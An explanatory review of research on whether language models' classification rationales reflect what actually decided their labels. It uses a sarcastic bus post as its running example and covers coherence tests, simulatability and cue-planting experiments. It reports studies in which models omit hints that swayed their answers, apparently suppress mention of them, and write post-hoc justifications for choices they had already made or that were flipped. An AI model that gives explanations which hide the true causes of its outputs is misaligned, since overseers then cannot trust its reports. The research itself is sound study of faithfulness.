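# Do the reasons a language model gives for a classification track the label, and what does their consistency across prompts show?

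## What is a classification rationale, and what would it mean for it to track the label?

Large language models, programs that generate text, can sort texts and images into categories from written instructions alone. The user describes the categories and supplies an item, and the model returns a *label*, the category or score it assigns. Users often ask for a short written reason too, called the *rationale*. It reads like an account of how the model reached the label, and people treat it as one.

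Researchers who annotate data with models use rationales for quality control. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of models that label classroom talk, found that the wording of a rationale helps to predict whether the label is wrong, so a team can send doubtful cases to a human. Content moderators see rationales in their review queues. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a moderation model whose reasoning developers can review to understand its decisions. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), the main purpose of such explanations is to make human judgements faster, more accurate and more consistent. Evaluators also use models to judge other systems' output. In *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026), a judge model compares several summaries of a document and returns a verdict with a rationale.

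An annotation team that wants to catch wrong labels only needs the wording of a rationale to correlate with labeling errors, but a platform that tells a user why it removed her post needs the stated reason to be the actual reason for the removal.

### One post, two prompts

Take an invented post:

> Bus 14 cancelled again. Love how much walking I get to do now.

Most readers will take the post as sarcastic, though someone who enjoys walking could mean it sincerely. Suppose a model is asked, in two different wordings, to label the post "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic" and add a rationale of at most 25 words. *Prompt variants* are rewordings like these that keep the task, the categories and the output format the same.

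| Variant | Instruction | Label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Decide whether this post is sarcastic or non-sarcastic. Give a classification and a short rationale. | sarcastic | The writer professes to love the extra walking right after reporting a cancelled bus. The praise clashes with the event. |
| B | Is the author of the post below being sarcastic? Classify it as sarcastic or non-sarcastic, with a brief rationale. | sarcastic | Nobody welcomes a cancelled bus, so the enthusiasm about walking is ironic. |

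The set-up follows *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) on 2,409 text-image pairs, with three surface-level rewordings of each task prompt. The results suggest that a plausible rationale is easy to produce. In one example, two models labelled a pair sarcastic and two labelled it non-sarcastic, and the researchers found all four rationales reasonable.

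In the bus example, the label is the same under both variants (*label stability*, at least for one item and two wordings), and the rationales make the same point. One possible explanation is that the model responds to the clash between the bad news and the cheerful tone, and would do so however the request was phrased. Another is that sarcastic complaints in the training data often contain the words "Love how", and the model labels any post with those words sarcastic. Changing the post to "Bus 14 is back. Love how little walking I have to do now." would separate the two explanations, because it keeps the phrase but removes the clash. We can't tell from the table which label the edited post would get.

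### The two output orders

A model can generate the reason before the label (*rationale-first*) or after it (*label-first*). *e-SNLI* (2018) built systems of both kinds for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, under the names ExplainThenPredict and PredictAndExplain. Write $x$ for everything the model receives, instructions and item together, $y$ for the label and $r$ for the rationale. Rationale-first generation is

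$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

and label-first generation is

$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y).$$

Both formulas apply the chain rule, which can factor any joint distribution in either order. They differ in substance because the model samples in the order shown. The two orders also need different instructions, and therefore a different $x$, so the joint distributions on the left may differ. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compares the two orders. One of its trained models, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 77.0 over five Chinese-language tasks when it gave the label straight away and 65.5 when it wrote a rationale first. An untuned model with 7 billion parameters scored slightly higher with the rationale first, at 64.1 compared with 62.9.

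A label-first rationale cannot have caused its label, because the model generates the label before the rationale and the factor $p(y \mid x)$ contains no $r$. Shi and colleagues used this independence when they built their training data. They put the correct label into the prompt, asked the model for reasoning that leads to it, and got better rationales than without it. So a model can write a good justification for a label it did not produce.

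The *request* for a rationale is part of $x$, so it can affect the label whether the label or the rationale comes first. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise this as a reason to doubt models' explanations of themselves. Requesting the rationale only after the model has given its label avoids the problem. The label-first prompts in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) ask only for an answer about an image, and a second message then asks why the model gave that answer.

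Models that reason in a hidden channel before they answer complicate things further. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends asking the model to decide and then justify briefly, and the sample output has the violation flag at the top and the rationale at the bottom. That looks label-first. But the model has produced a stretch of reasoning $h$ before either field, so the process is

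$$p(h \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, h)\, p(r \mid x, h, y).$$

The visible rationale still comes too late to affect the label. The hidden text comes before the label and may have shaped both it and the rationale. Anyone who looks only at the order of the output fields will miss this.

A rationale written after the label can still be true, because the model has the whole post in its context. But this order gives no assurance that the features in the rationale are the ones that influenced the label.

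When the rationale comes first, it is in the context when the model generates the label, so it can affect the label. But $x$ is in the context too, so the model may not use the rationale. Suppose the probability of "sarcastic" for the bus post is 0.97 both after a rationale about the clash and after an idle remark about timetables. Then $p(y \mid x, r)$ does not vary with $r$, and the rationale has no effect on the label. The original ExplainThenPredict design kept the model from bypassing the rationale. As *NILE* (2020) describes it, the second stage predicted the label from the explanation alone, which replaces $p(y \mid x, r)$ with $p(y \mid r)$. Even then, a model might lean towards "sarcastic" on reading "Love how" and generate whatever argument fits. *NILE* argues that neither order gives a natural way to test how sensitive the prediction is to the explanation.

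There is direct evidence that models commit to a choice before they write any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to recover the final answer from activations that preceded the written reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction affected the answer far more than equally large shifts at right angles to it, so the early signal helps cause the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found a similar early signal for whether a model would call an external tool. Their interventions flipped that choice in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning text then often justified the flipped choice.

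By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found little sign of early commitment. When the experiment cut the reasoning off after its first step, the model already had the correct answer in fewer than 5 per cent of the trials that ended in a correct answer. The findings are compatible if early commitment depends on the task. When a problem has several intermediate results, the model has little to commit to at the outset. Classifying the bus post involves no intermediate results, and Shi and colleagues note that language-understanding tasks often need only the key parts of the input. Early commitment therefore looks more likely for classification than for multi-step problems, though this extrapolates from tool calls and reasoning tasks.

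### Four claims in one phrase

"The reasoning tracks the label" can mean any of the following.

- *Coherence*: the rationale, read by itself, supports the label it accompanies.
- *Faithfulness*: the rationale reports what in fact determined the label.
- *Rationale consistency*: the same item gets rationales of similar content under different prompt variants.
- *Judgement stability*: the same features of the item decide the label under every prompt variant, so that the label responds alike to changes in the item.

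Coherence and faithfulness are properties of a single output, while rationale consistency and judgement stability are properties of several outputs. A more important distinction is that coherence and rationale consistency can be judged by reading the text the model returns, whereas faithfulness and judgement stability concern what the label depends on, which reading the text can't establish.

These four properties need different tests. To test coherence, researchers hide the label and have a second model guess it from the rationale. To test faithfulness, they change the item or the rationale and see whether the label changes. To test rationale consistency, they measure how similar the rationales are across prompt variants. To test judgement stability, they make the same changes to the item under every prompt variant.

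The bus post could have received its two "sarcastic" labels in any of the four ways below. The label is stable in all four, so its stability doesn't show which one occurred.

| What decides the label under A / under B | What the rationales mention under A / under B | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love how" / "Love how" | the clash / the clash | coherence, rationale consistency, judgement stability | faithfulness |
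| "Love how" / the clash | the clash / the clash | coherence, rationale consistency | judgement stability, and faithfulness under A |
| the clash plus "again" / the clash plus "again" | the clash / "again" | coherence, judgement stability, faithfulness in part | rationale consistency |
| "Love how" / "Love how" | "Love how" / "Love how" | faithfulness, rationale consistency, judgement stability | coherence |

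The top two rows fit the wording of the rationales shown earlier equally well, but they imply different labels for the edited post about the returning bus. If the phrase decides the label under both variants, the edited post is "sarcastic" under both. If the phrase decides the label only under A, the edited post is "sarcastic" under A and "non-sarcastic" under B. In that case, the model was making a different judgement under each variant, even though its judgement had looked stable.

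In the third row, the rationales differ although the judgement is stable. Two cues jointly decide the label, but each rationale is limited to 25 words and includes only one of them. Differing rationales are therefore weaker evidence of a shifting judgement than they seem.

The combination in the bottom row is odd but possible. "The post contains the words 'Love how'" is a true report of the cause but a poor argument for the label, since many sincere posts also contain those words.

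Agreement between two rationales would establish that the model's judgement is stable if both were faithful and left out nothing that mattered. The inference depends on that condition, and consistency does not show that it holds.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its training rewards explanations that resemble what people write, whether or not they are true of the model being explained. They think confusing the two properties is dangerous,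 and imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations. Someone who knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but the highlights would never show what the model relied on. The classroom study is a real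 example. Its rationales successfully flag wrong labels, but *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* cautions that they may not represent the model's internal reasoning. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, which is useful, but not that it has explained a decision.

Coherence is narrower than plausibility. The rationale "The post ends with three laughing emojis, so the writer is joking" is coherent because it supports the label "sarcastic" when read by itself, but it is implausible to anyone who has seen the post, which has no emojis. Published uses of the term "faithfulness" can be misleading here. Shi and colleagues list it among their quality criteria and define it as accurate reflection of the input text and the final label. That definition combines coherence with accuracy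 about the item, but doesn't address what determined the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg also relate faithfulness to consistency. They observe that much of the literature assumes a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. They add that the assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, because a proof would have to cover a very large number of inputs. For language models, even the disproof is unreliable. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's output, so two prompts that look equivalent to a person may not be similar inputs for the model.

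Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will pass a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies. They ask for degrees of faithfulness instead, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and reports that models' explanations of themselves do help. An observer who has read the two rationales for the bus post would predict "non-sarcastic" for the post about the returning bus. In the second row of the table, that prediction is right under variant B and wrong under variant A, even though the two rationales make the same point.

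## Does the rationale support the label it comes with?

Suppose a model labels the bus post "non-sarcastic" and adds the rationale "Nobody welcomes a cancelled bus, so the enthusiasm about walking is ironic." The rationale supports the other label. A person reading the output can see the contradiction, but a researcher with two million rationales needs an automatic test. Keyword rules search the rationales for phrases that clash with the label. A judge model receives the label and the rationale and outputs whether they agree. A reader model receives the rationale without the label and predicts the label.

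### Keyword rules

A keyword rule pairs a label with phrases that should not appear in its rationale. For posts like the one about the bus, a rule could flag every "non-sarcastic" label whose rationale contains "ironic" or "mocking". It would also have to recognise negation, because "the writer is not being ironic" fits that label.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) applied such rules in *Global Automation Atlas*, using a Gemini model to label 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries, or about 2.3 million task-country pairs. The main label is an exposure level from 0 to 3. At level 0, current technology offers no realistic way to automate the task in that country. At level 1, it can assist workers without reducing the labour needed. At level 2, it can take over a meaningful part of the task, and at level 3, a large share. Levels 2 and 3 count as "exposed". The model also labelled whether technology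 would mainly replace or assist workers and whether the automation depends on AI, and it wrote a rationale of at most 35 words.

Five rules flagged 2,654 of 2,320,863 rationales, or 0.11 per cent. A few rationales broke more than one rule.

| Label | What the rule looks for in the rationale | Rationales checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure level 3 | a denial that automation is possible | 175,802 | 19 |
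| Exposure level 0 | standard automation that already exists | 794,423 | 549 |
| Technology mainly assists workers | replacement of workers | 95,375 | 1 |
| Technology mainly replaces workers | technology that only assists | 357,000 | 0 |
| Automation does not depend on AI | AI, language models or machine learning | 1,673,970 | 2,099 |

Garg and colleagues warn that 0.11 per cent is not an error rate, because keyword rules miss subtle contradictions and flag some harmless wording. The two rules about exposure also apply only to levels 0 and 3, while the boundary that matters most, between exposed and unexposed tasks, lies between levels 1 and 2. A level 2 rationale that describes technology as merely assistive would contradict its label, but a rule would catch it only if the task also had the "mainly replaces workers" label. The low count shows that blatant contradictions are rare at the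 two ends of the scale, but it is much weaker evidence about the middle, which holds 58 per cent of the pairs.

### A judge that sees both the label and the rationale

A judge model can follow an argument that contains none of the expected keywords. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used one to check explanations of verdicts on computer programs. Five models from 2024 and 2025 decided whether short programs met written requirements. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt called for only a yes or no, a second for the verdict and then a brief explanation, and a third for the verdict, an explanation and a corrected program.

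Jin and Chen then told GPT-4o to classify each verdict and its explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, ignoring whether the program was correct. On MBPP, the largest of the three sets of programs, it judged 10 of GPT-4o's explanations and 141 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's to be contradictory or unclear under the second prompt. Jin and Chen give counts rather than rates, but their error figures imply a little over 500 tasks in this set, so roughly 1,000 verdicts per model and prompt. If every verdict came with an explanation, GPT-4o judged about 1 per cent of its own explanations and about 14 per cent of Gemini's to be contradictory or unclear.

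Asking the models for a corrected program as well had mixed effects. On MBPP, GPT-4o's count rose from 10 to 17 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 60 to 89, while Gemini's fell from 141 to 97. On QuixBugs, a much smaller set, Mistral Small's count rose from 2 to 18.

GPT-4o and Gemini also usually contradicted themselves in opposite ways. In 93 per cent of its 61 contradictions, GPT-4o rejected a program and then described it as satisfactory. In 88 per cent of its 147, Gemini accepted a program and then described a defect in it. A developer who read only the verdicts would make needless repairs with GPT-4o and miss Gemini's warnings.

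These comparisons depend on the judge, and GPT-4o judged its own explanations as well as those of other models. Its low count may partly reflect a bias towards text that resembles its own. More generally, any judge that is shown the label can read an ambiguous explanation as support for it, and hiding the label prevents this.

### A reader that guesses the hidden label

Write $g$ for the reader model, $x_i$ for an item with the description of the categories, $r_i$ for the rationale and $y_i$ for the label that the first model assigned. The reader's score is the share of items for which it recovers that label:

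$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i, r_i) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the reader's guess matches the label the model gave, even if that label is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the model labels a sincere post sarcastic, a coherent rationale should lead the reader to label it sarcastic too.

A high score means little by itself. Most readers would guess "sarcastic" for the bus post without any rationale. The score therefore has to be compared with the reader's success when it sees only the item:

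$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i, r_i) = y_i\right] - \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i) = y_i\right]\Big)$$

Researchers call this gain *simulatability* because it measures how much the rationale helps an observer simulate the model. Suppose a reader who is given the rationales recovers 95 per cent of the labels in both a set of obvious posts and a set of ambiguous ones. Without the rationales, the reader recovers 93 per cent in the obvious set and 60 per cent in the ambiguous set, so the rationales add 2 points in the first and 35 in the second. The gain in the obvious set is small because the reader could already recover almost all the labels, so it doesn't show that the rationales are bad.

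A reader that sees the post can also ignore the rationale and rely on its own opinion of the post. Coherence concerns only the rationale, so the stricter test is $g(r)$, the guess from the rationale alone, but this test makes another problem worse.

### When the rationale gives the label away

A reader will always recover the label from the rationale "This post is sarcastic because of its sarcastic tone", even though it gives no reason for the label. This problem is called *label leakage*. The rationale in the opening example also leaks its label, less obviously, through the word "ironic", but it contains a real argument too.

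*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score for how well explanations help an observer predict a model's output, controlling for leakage. The score was a response to the practice of grading explanations by their surface similarity to human ones, which rewards a model for writing what a person would write.

One way to control for leakage is to split the items into a leaking group, in which the reader can guess the label from the rationale alone, and a non-leaking group. The gain is then computed in each group and the two gains are averaged with equal weight:

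$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak the label. Without the rationales, a reader recovers 60 per cent of the labels in both the leaking and non-leaking groups. With them, the reader recovers all the labels in the leaking group and 65 per cent in the other, gains of 40 and 5 points. The average gain over all items is 33 points, because most items are in the leaking group. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is 22.5 points.

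The adjustment keeps a large number of leaking rationales from outweighing the rest, but it doesn't separate rationales that give a reason for the label from those that only state it. In classification, a good reason for a label will often reveal the label. For example, a reader who saw only "The praise clashes with the event" would guess "sarcastic", even though the sentence contains no label word. The procedure would therefore count it as leaking, along with "This post is sarcastic".

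Masking the label words before the reader sees the rationale would distinguish the two cases more directly. The reader could no longer get the label from "This post is sarcastic", but could still infer it from the sentence about the clash.

A model trained on coherent rationales will tend to write coherent ones. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. The model writes its rationale before its verdict, and its verdicts were 95.3 per cent accurate on 9,600 test texts. Su and colleagues report that the rationales generally support the verdicts.

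This is unsurprising given how the model was trained. Su and colleagues had GPT-5 write the rationales for the first stage of training and kept 19,684 of them, all from cases where GPT-5's verdict was correct. Each rationale was therefore written for the verdict it accompanied. The model was trained on thousands of examples in which the two matched, whether or not the rationales cited the features that would drive the trained model's own verdicts.

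### How reliable is the reader's score?

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) evaluated scores that measure whether a rationale supports its label. They used the label itself as a reference rationale, because its consistency with the label is beyond dispute. If the model answers "house", the reference rationale is "house". They required a score to be highest for this reference, to change when the rationale's meaning changes but not when only its wording does, and not to depend on the labelling model's accuracy.

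The experiments used T5 language models on e-SNLI, the collection of inference problems with human-written explanations, and on two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions. Some readers were *pretrained*, meaning they had learned from a large body of text before learning to guess labels. Others started from random values and learned only from the task. The e-SNLI results, in percentage points, were as follows.

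| Reader | Gain from the reference rationale (higher is better) | Change in the gain when the meaning changes (higher is better) | Difference in the gain between correctly and incorrectly labelled items (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, learned to guess the correct labels | −1.7 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Pretrained, learned to guess the model's labels | 9.1 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| Not pretrained, learned to guess the model's labels | 54.8 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

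The pretrained readers gained little or nothing from being given the answer. Chan and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from pretraining, which gets mixed up with the rationale's contribution. A reader that can already work out most of the labels has little room to improve. This also explains why the gain depends on whether the label is correct, because a competent reader will tend to reach correct labels unaided and need the rationale to reach wrong ones.

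The reader without pretraining did best on e-SNLI, but no reader did best on every dataset. On the first version of CoS-E, a change of meaning shifted one pretrained reader's score by 83.1 points, but shifted the score of the reader without pretraining by only 26.2.

Chan and colleagues describe the method in the middle row as very similar in spirit to that of Hase and colleagues. But they treated leakage separately, so their results don't show how well the leakage adjustment works. The two approaches also conflict, because *FRAME* requires the top score for a rationale that consists of the label, which is pure leakage.

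In a small study by Chan and colleagues, five annotators guessed answers to 50 commonsense questions. To remove the benefit of knowing English, the researchers replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", and let the annotators learn from examples. The reference rationale raised their accuracy by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 when the text was in plain English. But someone matching encrypted strings learns which strings go with which answers and can't follow an argument. A reader without pretraining has the same limitation. If a model happened to write longer rationales for sarcastic posts, such a reader could learn that pattern and score well. Judging coherence requires a reader that understands the text, and that reader will bring its own knowledge. The practical answer is to keep the capable reader and always report $g(x)$ beside $g(x, r)$.

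Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers move beyond such scores. The reference rationale is perfectly consistent with the label but provides almost no information about how the model reached it.

### The reader test in the Atlas

Garg and colleagues ran a reader test on 1,000 task-country pairs, 250 from each exposure level. The reader was GPT-5.4 mini, from a different developer than the Gemini model that had assigned the labels. It received the task description and the rationale, and recovered the exposed or unexposed status in 99.0 per cent of cases and the exact level in 71.5 per cent. It was never more than one level out, so only 10 of its 285 errors crossed the boundary between exposed and unexposed. In the other 275, it confused level 0 with level 1 or level 2 with level 3. The rationales made clear whether a task was labelled as exposed, but often not its exact level.

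The reader did not also guess the labels from the task descriptions alone, so how much the rationales helped is unknown. Because the sample was balanced, random guessing would get the binary status right 50 per cent of the time, but a capable model that knows the task should do much better. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 18,169 tasks without any rationale and agreed with Gemini on exposed status for 75.1 per cent of them and on the exact level for 48.1 per cent. Subtracting these figures from the reader's scores would give a rough estimate of the gain, 23.9 percentage points for exposed status and 23.4 for the exact level.

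However, the two figures in the subtraction come from different samples. The 18,169 tasks had no country attached and were not balanced across levels. Balancing the reader test gave extra weight to level 3, where exposed status is presumably easy to guess, and this would raise the true baseline. The labels in the reader test also depended on the country, which could lower the baseline. The rationales may therefore have contributed more or less than 24 points.

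The prompt that produced the rationales also made a high score likely. It required the model to settle the labels first and then write explanations consistent with them, giving the main economic reason for the "assigned exposure". At levels 0 and 1, the model had to "explain why the task remains assistive or non-automated", which means stating that the task is unexposed. The rationale for wound care in Greece, for example, ends by stating that current technology can't reliably automate the task or substitute for the worker. A reader can recognize such a task as unexposed with little need to weigh the reasons. Levels 0 and 1 shared this instruction, which may also be why the reader had trouble telling them apart.

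Garg and colleagues limit their claims to what the test can support. They take the result as evidence of internal coherence, especially for the binary label, but say it does not establish that the rationale faithfully records the model's internal reasoning. They treat the recurring themes they later find in the rationales as hypotheses.

### Coherent reasons for changing and mistaken labels

In the same appendix, Garg and colleagues tested label stability by having another model reword the labelling prompt in three ways. The rewordings changed the wording, sentence structure and order of the sections but kept the categories, thresholds and output format. Gemini then relabelled 1,000 tasks, with no country attached, under each version. Its labels matched the original exposed or unexposed status in 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 per cent of cases, so between 113 and 157 tasks switched status, depending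 on the version. Between 96 and 98 per cent of the tasks stayed within one level of the original.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the wording. The main labelling run used a temperature of 1.0, at which the model's output can vary by chance. The comparison with the original labels does not separate the effect of rewording from the *rerun baseline*, the variation between runs of the identical prompt. Whatever the cause, the task and the categories did not determine the label for more than a tenth of the tasks.

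The reader test covered different items, so the two results can't be combined exactly. But suppose the rationales under the reworded prompts were as coherent as those in the reader test. Then about 20 of the 2,000 rationales from the original prompt and one rewording would support the opposite label, far too few to account for 113 changes. For most of the tasks that changed sides, the model would have given two opposite labels, each with a rationale that supports it, and both outputs would pass a coherence test.

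The code-review study found the same for plainly wrong verdicts. When GPT-4o had to give a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program, it rejected 451 correct programs from MBPP. Only 17 of its explanations for that set under that prompt were contradictory or unclear, so the judge accepted at least 434 explanations as supporting the mistaken rejections. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that the five models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half alleged an error in the program's logic, and 14.1 per cent relied on a requirement that the task did not contain.

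Asking for an explanation contributed to these mistakes, even though the verdict came first. On HumanEval, another of the three sets, GPT-4o rejected 26.2 per cent of the correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 58.5 per cent when it also asked for an explanation. The effect varied between models. On MBPP, Mistral Small's rate of mistaken rejections fell from 60.9 to 47.8 per cent when the prompt also asked for an explanation. A team that adds a rationale field to check its labels may therefore get different labels than it would have without the field.

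A model can give a doubtful reason for a correct verdict. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy programs from HumanEval, its explanations matched the known symptom in 98.2 per cent of cases, but the known type of bug in only 59.1 per cent. The second figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the mismatches are disagreements about how to classify a bug that the model had found. In one example, a function that should count the digits of a number contained a loop with the wrong stopping value. The explanation pointed to the stopping condition but described the fault as missing logic, and this counted as a mismatch because the official category was a misused value.

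Coherence tests are still worth running because they find outputs whose rationale doesn't support the label, which a human reviewer can't rely on. But a rationale that fails the test can still be faithful, like the one that reports only that the post contains the words "Love how". Passing the test also doesn't show that the stated reason influenced the label, since a model can choose a label on other grounds and then write a rationale to fit. The Atlas prompt told the model to do something close to this.

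## Does the label depend on the reasons given?

Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a stated reason influenced the label. They change the prompt, the reasoning text, the model's internal state or the item being classified, and check whether the effect on the label matches what the rationale implies.

### Planting a cue

The simplest intervention is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the label. Suppose a model labels the bus post "sarcastic", and a second prompt adds the line "I think this one is sincere." If the label switches to "non-sarcastic", the added line probably caused the switch, though labels can also vary by chance between runs. If the line did cause it, a rationale that says only that the writer enjoys walking is unfaithful, because it omits the line.

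The usual score is an acknowledgement rate:

$$A = \frac{\text{items whose label switches to the cue's answer and whose rationale mentions the cue}}{\text{items whose label switches to the cue's answer}}$$

Items whose label stays the same don't count, because the cue may have had no effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, planting patterns in a prompt's example questions or attributing an answer to an authority. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features shifted models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39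 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from around the start of 2026. The experiment covered 498 questions in 41,832 runs, and a hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of those runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the rate across models was 53.9 per cent.

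These rates describe the models' reasoning, which users of a labelling system may never see. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and then suppress any mention of it. A simpler possibility is that a short answer has less room to mention it. Either way, a 25-word rationale attached to a label is more like a final answer than a reasoning trace, so the lower figure is the better guide to how often rationales would acknowledge a hint.

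The rates also depend on which classifier is used to identify acknowledgements. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the user-suggestion hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences in these rates are therefore weak evidence that models differ.

A high acknowledgement rate shows that a model tends to report one conspicuous cause that an experimenter added, but not that it would report the influence of "Love how", which is part of the post. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) criticise cue tests as narrow because they involve one known input feature and one predefined change in output. They cite Hase and Potts, whose method gained 35 points in a cue setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

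Karvonen and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from a model's odd behaviour to its cause. An automated investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. An explanation of the error that left out the parameter names would therefore have missed the main cause.

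The same procedure works for labels. A researcher can replace "Love how" with "I enjoy how", run both versions many times and compare how often the model labels each one "sarcastic". Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the investigator's written explanations are likely to be partly wrong or to miss important causes.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

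When the rationale comes before the label, researchers can alter the rationale. If the model bases the label on the rationale, deleting the text or reversing its argument should change the label. Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. According to Young, the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

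*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used two such tests on five small models and four yes-or-no classification tasks. The models had to decide whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from premises, whether a behaviour was socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model on each task, the study took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in one test and with an altered version that implied the opposite answer in the other.

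Deleting the reasoning changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where 52 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's answers changed. Misleading reasoning had a larger effect. On the anachronism task, it changed more than half of each model's answers, although reasoning contributed least to accuracy on that task.

Taken alone, the first test, which deletes the rationale, usually suggests that the label doesn't depend on it, while the second, which supplies a misleading one, suggests that it does. The results are compatible because these models could usually reach the answer without their reasoning, but many would abandon it when given text that argued for the opposite. Deletion is the more relevant test for most labelling work, because the model ordinarily writes its own rationale, which will tend to agree with the answer it was already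 likely to give.

A model can fail a faithfulness test without being defective. If an experimenter inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning and the model ignores it and answers correctly, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful because the answer no longer follows from it, but users probably want this behaviour.

Even when changing the rationale changes the label, the rationale may omit what led the model to that label. Suppose the phrase "Love how" causes the model to write about the clash between the cancelled bus and the cheerful tone, and that text then causes it to output the label "sarcastic". Deleting the rationale would change the label, but the rationale doesn't mention "Love how".

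### Reading the answer before the reasoning

The probe in the same study tests whether the answer exists before the model has written any reasoning. At the last word of the prompt, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, its activation. Write $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ for the average activation over items that the model will end up answering "yes", and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ for the average over the others. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

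$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new item gets a high score if its activation points in a similar direction to $w$. The study reports the probe's *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" item scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models and the change in accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

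| Task | AUC of the probe | Change in accuracy with reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

If the reasoning produced the answer, the answer should be hard to predict before the reasoning begins. On the first two tasks, it was almost perfectly predictable at that point. This shows that the answer was already available before the reasoning began, but a rationale written afterwards can still be true.

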